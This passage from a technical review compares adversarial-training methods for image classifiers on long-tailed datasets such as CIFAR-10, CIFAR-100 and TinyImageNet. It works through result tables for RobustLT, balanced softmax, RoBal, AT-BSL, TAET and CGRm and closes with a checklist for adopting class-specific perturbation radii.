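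z₊ − z₋ = 2M⟨w,x⟩/σ² + ln K

and balanced softmax removes the ln K. This moves the boundary by ln K divided by 2M/σ², or σ² ln K/(2M), which is the whole single-radius intercept. Unlike unequal radii, the correction works at any K.

Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, tested the same shift during and after training. They used a wide residual network with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at K = 50:

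| Correction | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Add τ ln nᵢ to the scores during training | 74.46% | 32.45% | 30.55% |
| Subtract τ ln nᵢ from the scores after training | 74.25% | 31.95% | 30.45% |

The two corrections give nearly the same results, as expected if balanced softmax mainly moves the boundary. Both raise natural accuracy by 12 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by little more than 2. So most of the images that the shift corrects are still close enough to the boundary for an attack to push them back over it.

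### RoBal, REAT, AT-BSL and TAET

Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, adds three things to the log-count term. The first is a cosine classifier, which scores each class by the angle between the image's features and the class's weights. It ignores the lengths of both because tail classes tend to have shorter weight vectors. The second is a margin by which the correct class's score must exceed the others during training. This margin is larger for common classes, to offset the advantage the log-count term gives them. The third is a penalty like the one in TRADES.

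The cosine classifier makes RoBal look more robust than it is. In Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, multiplying RoBal's scores by 10 while generating the attack cut its robust accuracy at K = 50 from 38.5% to 33.5%. Normalising the features and weights shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, and the multiplication restores them. Their method, REAT, starts from balanced softmax and adds a penalty that pushes the features of tail classes away from those of other classes. It also weights the loss that generates the attacks, so that fewer attacked images end up in the common classes. As printed, however, the weight multiplies an example's whole loss, which doesn't change the sign of the gradient. PGD uses only the sign, so the weights should have almost no effect on the attacks. Together, the two additions raised accuracy under AutoAttack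 from 31.15% to 32.08%, with standard errors of 0.49 and 0.12 points.

AT-BSL is plain adversarial training with balanced softmax. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, arrived at it by adding RoBal's components one at a time. Balanced softmax alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.75% to 29.48%. The full RoBal reached 29.54% but needed almost twice the time and memory. Adding the cosine classifier to balanced softmax raised accuracy under PGD by 2.8 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 1.1, which fits the finding about weak gradients. They also found that data augmentation, such as random shears and colour changes, makes AT-BSL more robust on long-tailed data, whereas earlier work on balanced data found no such benefit from augmentation alone.

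Wang and colleagues criticise methods that rely on class counts. They also object that the robustness of balanced softmax peaks early, at around epoch 25 of 100 in their runs. Their method, TAET, uses ordinary training for the first 40 epochs, apparently with clean images, and then switches to adversarial training. The adversarial loss averages over classes instead of images and adds penalties when some classes have much higher losses than others. Giving every class equal weight corrects for class counts, even though the formula doesn't contain them. At K = 10, TAET had a balanced robustness of 30.6% under AutoAttack, against 25.3% for AT-BSL. However, the ranking depends on the training recipe. When Zhang and colleagues ran AT-BSL with augmentation at the same K, it was more robust under PGD than TAET, at 46.4% against 42.4%.

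### RobustLT on top of these methods

As a single correction, balanced softmax seems better than unequal radii. When Zhao and colleagues added each to plain adversarial training at K = 50, balanced softmax had a tail robust accuracy of 22.8% and RobustLT 18.6%. But RobustLT changes only the attacks, so one can combine it with any of the four methods. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at K = 100, with robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD:

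| Base method | Natural, alone | Natural, with RobustLT | Robust, alone | Robust, with RobustLT | Tail robust, alone | Tail robust, with RobustLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51.01% | 53.12% | 25.18% | 27.23% | 10.87% | 13.73% |
| RoBal | 69.42% | 68.74% | 29.01% | 34.60% | 18.45% | 26.89% |
| REAT | 64.88% | 67.71% | 26.27% | 30.58% | 14.31% | 21.17% |
| AT-BSL | 75.08% | 73.54% | 34.94% | 39.25% | 26.39% | 32.28% |
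| TAET | 57.89% | 62.02% | 27.79% | 30.56% | 20.28% | 24.45% |

RobustLT raises tail accuracy by 2.9 points with plain adversarial training and by between 4.2 and 8.4 points with the other methods. The standard deviations of the tail figures are all below 0.9 points, so chance can't explain most of these gains. The common classes lose a moderate amount of robust accuracy. Going by the figures, robust accuracy on planes and cars fell from 69% to 67% with AT-BSL and from 71% to 65% with RoBal.

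The gain on RoBal should be treated with some caution because PGD overestimates RoBal's robustness. At K = 50, Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack. Under that attack, RobustLT raised overall accuracy by 2.9 points with REAT and with AT-BSL, 2.1 with RoBal, 1.8 with TAET and 1.3 with plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training again gains least, but RoBal no longer gains most, and the gains are smaller than under PGD. With AT-BSL, for example, the gain under PGD was 4.1 points.

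The pattern is also weaker on CIFAR-100. At K = 50, RobustLT raised tail robust accuracy by 1.1 points for AT-BSL and 1.4 for plain adversarial training, but by about 2.0 each for RoBal and REAT.

### Why might two corrections add up?

Unequal radii shouldn't help in the linear model if the loss already corrects for class counts. In the 16-feature example with K = 10 and a test radius of 0.25, a count-corrected loss with equal radii gives both classes an error of 0.135%. Training with the balancing radii of 0.25 and 0.48 as well corrects for the imbalance a second time and moves the boundary past the midpoint. The error becomes 0.54% for the majority and 0.03% for the minority, so the mean error roughly doubles.

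Image models are far from balanced even after the loss correction. In the table, AT-BSL without RobustLT is robust on 69% of plane and car images but only 26% of images in the tail classes. At K = 100, the training set contains 50 trucks. A network can fit those 50 and still give new trucks low scores, in which case the log-count term corrects too little. This leaves a gap that unequal radii could narrow.

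The linear model also suggests why they might close it more easily with a corrected loss. With the ordinary loss, a larger minority radius shifts the midpoint in the minority's favour but increases the ln K term, which can make the net effect harmful. A count-corrected loss removes the ln K term, so only the helpful effect remains. In the four-coordinate example with K = 10, we can raise the minority's training radius from 0.5 to 0.6 and test both classes at 0.5:

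| Loss | Minority's error before | Minority's error after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 57.1% |
| Count-corrected | 15.9% | 13.6% |

With the corrected loss, the majority's error rises from 15.9% to 18.4%. Plain adversarial training on long-tailed images probably resembles the first row more than the second, since its errors on tail classes under attack are well above 50%. This would explain why RobustLT helps it less.

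Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model biased towards common classes generates biased attacks, which reinforce the bias even when the loss is corrected. That may well happen, but it doesn't fit the pattern of gains. The most biased model should benefit most from better attacks, but plain adversarial training benefited least of the five.

With AT-BSL and RoBal, the natural accuracies are a sign that more than the intercept changes. When RobustLT raised AT-BSL's tail robust accuracy by 5.9 points at K = 100, tail natural accuracy *fell* from 70.6% to 68.9%. With RoBal it stayed at 63%, while tail robust accuracy rose by 8.4 points. Moving the boundary away from the tail classes should have raised both. Higher robust accuracy without higher natural accuracy is what one would expect from stronger training attacks in general, and RobustLT does use stronger attacks on these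 classes. At K = 100, its formula gives all eight tail classes a radius above 9/255, and the ten radii have a plain average of 10.9/255. (REAT and TAET don't show this pattern, since their tail classes improved on both measures.)

### How much could the warm-up explain?

RobustLT gradually increases the radii, multiplying every class's radius by the same factor. This increase lasts for 80% of the training run in these CIFAR-10 experiments, or the whole run with TAET. None of the results in the table separates its effect from that of the unequal radii.

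The most direct evidence is Zhang and colleagues' sweep with AT-BSL as the base method, which varied α (how unequal the radii are) and β (how long the warm-up lasts). The longer warm-up helped even with equal radii, so part of the gain on AT-BSL comes from the warm-up. Raising α helped further, but it also raises the plain average of the radii, so this gain could come from larger radii rather than unequal ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require running AT-BSL with the same warm-up and a single radius of about 10/255.

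TAET's first stage gives a rough idea of how much an easy start helps, because it also treats all classes alike. Wang and colleagues found that it raised natural accuracy by 7.2 points and balanced robustness under AutoAttack by 1.0 at K = 10. If RobustLT's warm-up helped as much, it would account for between a third and three fifths of the 1.8 to 2.9 points that RobustLT adds to the count-corrected methods under AutoAttack. This is only a guess, because the methods and imbalance ratios differ so much.

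The warm-up doesn't obviously explain why count-corrected methods gain more than plain adversarial training, since RobustLT uses it with both. It could help count-corrected methods more if they were more prone to robust overfitting, because limiting full-strength attacks to the last fifth of the run would leave less time for overfitting. Wang and colleagues' early peak for balanced softmax suggests that they may be more prone to it. However, Zhang and colleagues trained AT-BSL with automatic augmentation, and Yue and colleagues found almost no robust overfitting with that kind of augmentation.

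### CGRm: both corrections in one method

CGRm, which Zhao and colleagues released in August 2026, uses a count-corrected loss and unequal radii from the start. It takes its radii and warm-up from RobustLT. With TRADES as the base method, the loss for an image of class y is

B(x) + w_y·β_y·D(x, x′) + λ·w_y·Σⱼ G_yj · max(0, m − z_y + zⱼ)

B is the balanced softmax loss on the clean image x, with τ = 1. D is the TRADES penalty, and x′ is the attacked image. The loss weight w_y and the penalty strength β_y come from the model's errors under attack. The last term uses the scores z for x′ and is positive whenever the score for class y does not exceed the score for another class j by at least the margin m.

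G_yj decides which rivals matter. It is proportional to

(share of attacked images of y that the model labels j) · √(nⱼ/n_max) / (distance between the two classes' average features)

At K = 50, the square root is 0.80 for cars and 0.18 for ships. If the model mistook trucks for cars as often as for ships, and both classes were equally close, the margin against cars would have more than four times the weight of the margin against ships.

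w_y and β_y are almost the same number, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as independent factors. Both are proportional to 1 plus the class's error score, apart from caps on extreme values and the base coefficient in β_y. For a class with twice the average score, each factor is 1.5 times its usual value, so together they multiply the TRADES penalty by 2.25.

The ablation used a residual network on CIFAR-10 at K = 50:

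| Version | Natural | Tail natural | Robust | Tail robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.29% | 62.39% | 34.92% | 27.06% |
| Without the count correction | 56.10% | 45.56% | 32.38% | 20.49% |
| Without w_y | 68.27% | 62.01% | 34.78% | 25.04% |
| Without β_y | 67.78% | 61.51% | 34.47% | 24.96% |
| Without the margin | 67.92% | 61.67% | 35.41% | 24.61% |
| Count correction only | 64.60% | 58.79% | 32.96% | 22.31% |

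Removing the count correction lowers tail robust accuracy by 6.6 points and tail natural accuracy by 17 points, far more than removing any other component. The error-driven weights and the margin also favour rare classes, but they don't replace it. Dropping w_y has nearly the same effect as dropping β_y, as expected if they are nearly the same factor. The results have no error bars, so the differences of two or three points are less certain than the effect of the count correction.

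Every row uses unequal radii, including the "count correction only" version, which keeps RobustLT's radii and warm-up. That version's tail robust accuracy is 3.7 points above that of RobustLT on ordinary TRADES, which suggests that a count correction helps when the radii are already unequal. Testing whether unequal radii help when the loss already corrects for class counts would require a run of the full method with every radius at 8/255 and the warm-up unchanged. Without that run, it is unknown how much of CGRm's robustness comes from unequal radii.

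## When do the rules fail on other data, models and attacks?

Zhao and colleagues, who developed the rival method CGRm, ran the broadest test of RobustLT outside its original paper. They trained three base methods with and without RobustLT, CFA and DAFA, on three data sets and three networks. RobustLT usually raised robust accuracy on tail classes, but the gains ranged from zero to ten points.

### The re-runs

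The table shows the change in tail robust accuracy, in percentage points, from adding RobustLT to each base method. The imbalance ratio is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for the other two data sets. The first three result columns use twenty-step PGD, and the AutoAttack column is for a wide residual network.

| Base method | Data | ResNet | PreActResNet | Wide ResNet | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
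| Plain | CIFAR-10 | +5.41 | +5.61 | +5.99 | +2.27 |
| Plain | CIFAR-100 | +2.67 | +2.67 | +1.73 | +0.01 |
| Plain | TinyImageNet | +2.83 | +2.83 | – | +0.78 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | +1.91 | +5.25 | +1.91 | +1.15 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-100 | +1.00 | +1.59 | +1.52 | +1.17 |
| TRADES | TinyImageNet | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.99 | +0.35 |
| AWP | CIFAR-10 | +9.29 | −0.45 | +10.11 | +9.92 |
| AWP | CIFAR-100 | +0.41 | +0.55 | +1.35 | +1.22 |
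| AWP | TinyImageNet | −0.33 | −0.34 | +4.05 | +3.81 |

(The blank cell is a likely copying error. All four accuracies for RobustLT there are identical to those for balanced softmax in the same table.)

All three losses occur with AWP and are tiny. On TinyImageNet with a ResNet, tail robust accuracy fell from 12.95% to 12.62%, a difference of about 26 of the 8,000 tail test images. The gain can vanish, but losses this small don't show that RobustLT makes the tail less robust.

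The AWP result for CIFAR-10 on a PreActResNet is more worrying. Tail robust accuracy hardly changed (18.50% to 18.05%), but natural accuracy fell from 50.78% to 45.82% overall and from 39.05% to 32.91% on the tail. With an ordinary ResNet, RobustLT raised tail robust accuracy from 17.77% to 27.06%. The two networks differ mainly in whether normalisation and activation come before or after each convolution, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap. CFA and DAFA each had nearly the same tail accuracy on both networks, and so did CGRm, which uses RobustLT's radii. An unusual training run is a likelier explanation, but there are no repeated runs to check this.

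The large gains with AWP may be just as unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller gain on the same data with the same kind of wide network:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet classes | First 20 | All 200 |
| RobustLT settings | Tuned for each data set and base method | No retuning reported |
| Repeats | Three random draws of the training set | None reported |
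| Tail gain, plain, CIFAR-10, wide network | +2.65 | +5.99 |
| Tail gain, AWP, CIFAR-10, wide network | +1.56 | +10.11 |
| Tail gain, plain, CIFAR-100, wide network | +3.04 | +1.73 |

A competitor's re-runs are more favourable to RobustLT than the original results on CIFAR-10, but less favourable on CIFAR-100. Without error bars, it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the set-up.

Under AutoAttack, the weakest result is for plain training on CIFAR-100. Tail accuracy barely changed, from 15.53% to 15.54%, while overall accuracy fell from 17.42% to 16.91%. These figures imply that accuracy on the 20 most common classes fell from 25.0% to 22.4%.

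However, the AutoAttack and PGD results for plain training probably come from different models. On CIFAR-10, the wide network without RobustLT was 28.90% accurate under AutoAttack and 26.86% under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack and should lower accuracy more. The same reversal appears on the other two data sets. The PGD figures may come from a later checkpoint, after robust overfitting had set in. If so, RobustLT's six-point gain under PGD might partly reflect less overfitting.

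### Does RobustLT need a large network?

Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to AT-BSL on four networks and conclude that it suits large models better. One of the networks, DeiT-S, is a small vision transformer, a different kind of image model from the other three.

| Network | Tail robust accuracy, AT-BSL alone | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 28.60% ± 0.85 | 35.98% ± 0.79 |
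| ResNet-50 | 33.01% ± 0.17 | 34.07% ± 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 31.50% ± 0.28 | 32.49% ± 0.59 |
| DeiT-S | 27.95% ± 0.86 | 28.66% ± 0.31 |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because ResNet-50 has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18 but doesn't gain more. The wide network started about three points below ResNet-18 on the tail, so it had more room to improve, and it trained with different data augmentation. In the re-runs with plain adversarial training, all three networks gained between 5.4 and 6.0 points on CIFAR-10, so small networks don't always benefit less.

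Another test used 20 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at 64 × 64 pixels and K = 50. Tail robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points with the wide network and by 0.25 with DeiT-S. Both gains are too small to distinguish from chance with three runs.

### Do error-driven rules carry over better?

DAFA was the most consistent method in the re-runs. It raised tail robust accuracy under PGD in all 27 combinations of data set, network and base method, and in all nine under AutoAttack. Under PGD, CFA lowered it in seven of the 27, and RobustLT in three of 26, excluding the doubtful cell. DAFA also changes the loss weights, so its consistency isn't necessarily due to its radii.

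CFA and FRL have also given disappointing results on balanced data. Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* tested both with a small residual network on the full CIFAR-100. Adding CFA to plain adversarial training lowered average robust accuracy from 22.3% to 17.9%, and the worst class stayed at zero. Adding FRL to TRADES lowered the average from 19.6% to 15.9% and raised the worst class from 0% to 1%, or one image. The evidence on CFA is mixed, because adding it to TRADES raised the average slightly, from 19.6% to 20.8%, and adding it to plain adversarial training raised overall robust accuracy in the re-runs on long-tailed CIFAR-100. The results on balanced CIFAR-100 also come from one small network without repeated runs.

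### What could explain the failures?

Five explanations are plausible. Each has some evidence behind it, but no experiment links any of them to a particular failure in the re-runs.

**Class counts are a poor guide to difficulty.** Zhao and colleagues argue this, and results on balanced data support them. In Ahn's experiments, chairs and foxes had the same number of training images, so a rule based on counts would give them the same radius. Robustness on chairs rose with the training radius up to 6/255, but robustness on foxes stayed below 5% at every radius from 1/255 to 16/255. It remains a conjecture that such mismatches limit RobustLT's gains on long-tailed data.

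**One radius per class can't adjust each boundary separately.** In the re-runs, the models often classified attacked images of rare classes as particular common classes. In the linear model, the difference between two classes' radii moves the boundary between them. But ten classes have 45 pairs and only nine independent differences in radius, and 200 classes have 19,900 pairs and only 199 independent differences.

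This might explain the weak results on TinyImageNet, where a class has more potential neighbours when all 200 classes are present. The radii hardly change with the number of classes. At K = 10 and α = 0.3, they range from 5.6/255 to about 10.6/255 with 20 classes, and from 5.6/255 to about 10.3/255 with 200. Nobody has tested whether having more neighbours reduces the gain.

**The settings may not transfer.** Zhang and colleagues set the warm-up to 80% of training for most base methods on CIFAR-10. On their TinyImageNet subset, they chose 20% for plain training and AWP, but 80% for TAET. In a 110-epoch run, the radii would reach full size at epoch 23 with the shorter warm-up and at epoch 89 with the longer one. A poor choice of warm-up could well explain why results with AWP did not improve on TinyImageNet. It is a less convincing explanation for the PreActResNet result on CIFAR-10, where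 natural accuracy fell, because too long a warm-up usually raises natural accuracy.

**Large radii may be harmful when there are few examples.** Rare classes do overfit on long-tailed CIFAR-10, where Cho and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint with its last. With AT-BSL, robust accuracy on trucks fell from 22.0% at the best checkpoint to 8.7% at the last, while overall robust accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.4%. With RoBal, robust accuracy on trucks fell from 33.1% to 15.9%. These networks were trained with a single radius, so the results don't show whether a larger radius makes overfitting worse. The experiments on balanced data suggest that it might even reduce overfitting.

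A large perturbation could also erase what makes an image recognisable. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It measured how far an attack moves an image's internal features away from those typical of its class, and found the largest shift in tail classes. Penalising this shift when generating attacks raised tail accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.1% to 15.8% on CIFAR-100 at K = 100. The rarest class has only five training images at that ratio, so the estimate of its typical features is rough. The experiments also kept the radius fixed, so the harm from larger radii is still a conjecture.

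**Common classes may lose robustness because they train below the test radius.** They lost robustness in most CIFAR-10 re-runs, most of all with AWP on a ResNet, where the figures imply that robust accuracy on planes and cars fell from 86.4% to 75.2%. But the small training radius may not be the cause, because moving the boundary in favour of rare classes would have the same effect. With plain training on the same network, accuracy on planes and cars rose from 78.6% to 80.0%. If that run used the published settings, planes trained at 5.6/255, so training below 8/255 doesn't always make common classes less robust.

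### Unknown or changing class frequencies

RobustLT's assumption that class frequencies are known can fail. Labels may be missing or wrong, and new data may change the counts.

The formula is more sensitive to errors in estimated class counts for common classes than for rare ones, because √(ln K_y) rises steeply when K_y is close to 1. If long-tailed CIFAR-10 had a second class with 5,000 images, miscounting them as 4,500 would raise that class's radius from 5.6/255 to about 7.0/255 at α = 0.3. Miscounting 100 trucks as 90 would change their radius by only 0.1/255.

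In federated learning, many devices or institutions train a shared model without pooling their data, so none of them may have the overall class counts. Trucks could be the most common class on one device and the rarest overall. If that device set radii from its own counts, it could give trucks the smallest radius even though it holds most of the truck images. *FedCART* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies long-tailed adversarial training in this setting and addresses the imbalance by refining the classifier. The published RobustLT experiments all use pooled data.

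A change in class frequencies after training is a different problem. If the images within each class stay the same, so does the model's accuracy on each class, but the importance of each accuracy changes. Take the ResNet with AWP again. RobustLT lowered robust accuracy on planes and cars by 11.2 points and raised it on the tail by 9.3. If s is the share of attacks that target tail classes, the change in overall robust accuracy is about

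9.3s − 11.2(1 − s)

which is positive only if s is above 55%. On the balanced test set, s is 80%, so RobustLT comes out ahead. In the training proportions, it is 41%, and the model without RobustLT is better, at about 58% against 55%. An attacker who deliberately targets rare classes would make RobustLT worthwhile again.

### Other distributions, radii and kinds of data

The long-tailed training sets in both papers follow the same exponential curve, and the radii depend on the whole curve as well as on K. If one class had 5,000 images and nine others had 100 each, K would still be 50, but at α = 0.3 the formula would give each rare class a radius of 21.3/255, compared with 12.9/255 for trucks in long-tailed CIFAR-10.

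With only two classes, the radii can become far too large. For the brain scans that Li and colleagues used, where K is 713, RobustLT's formula at α = 0.3 would give the tumour class about 215 times the base radius. A fixed-length step, like the one in Li and colleagues' rule, avoids this problem.

The right settings may also depend on the test radius. RobustLT multiplies every radius by the same factor when ε changes, so the relative differences between classes stay the same. In the linear model they shouldn't. Take the 16-feature example with K = 10, and balance the classes by lowering the majority's radius and raising the minority's by the same amount:

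| Test radius | Required change in each radius, as a share of the test radius |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.50 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 38% |

A value of α that works at 8/255 may therefore be wrong at 4/255. All published RobustLT results use a test radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so they don't show whether this happens.

The result could also change under other norms. In a linear model with equal spread in all directions, the average ℓ∞ radius affects which features the classifier uses, but the average ℓ2 radius doesn't. If RobustLT's gains come partly from its larger average radius, that part might disappear under ℓ2 attacks.

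Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested medical images or tabular data, such as bank transactions. Wang and colleagues tested TAET on images of skin lesions, but TAET corrects the loss and doesn't vary the radii. Tabular data would need more than a new value of α, because a single radius makes little sense when one column is an age and another is an account balance. Attackers may also be unable to change some columns.

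### Checks before adopting a rule

Anyone considering class-specific radii can find most of these problems before relying on the model:

1. **Decide how much each class matters.** Estimate which classes attackers are likely to target and what each error would cost, then work out how large a loss on the common classes would be acceptable.
2. **Look at the radii and the attacked images.** Calculate every ε_y before training. If people can no longer recognise the images at the largest radius, cap it or lower α. The PGD steps must also be large enough to reach each radius.
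3. **Separate hard classes from rare ones.** Train an ordinary model and check its accuracy on each class. If a class has plenty of examples but still does badly, a rule based on counts is unlikely to help it.
4. **Compare with simpler changes.** Useful baselines are a count-corrected loss, a threshold adjusted after training, and a single radius equal to the plain average of the proposed ones. If the rule includes a warm-up, the single-radius run needs the same warm-up.
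5. **Tune on validation data and repeat the runs.** Choose the settings and the checkpoint by a measure that gives rare classes enough weight, such as balanced robustness. Compare the best and last checkpoints to see whether rare classes are overfitting.
6. **Use enough test images.** At a robust accuracy of about 18%, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes roughly 1,300 images, if we treat the two results as independent. With 100 images, only a difference of about 11 points would stand out.
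7. **Attack the finished model in the way that matters.** Run AutoAttack or another strong attack in the relevant norm and at several radii, and report natural and robust accuracy for each class.
8. **Repeat the checks when the data change.** New images can alter the class counts, and a different camera or hospital can change which classes are hard even if the counts stay the same.
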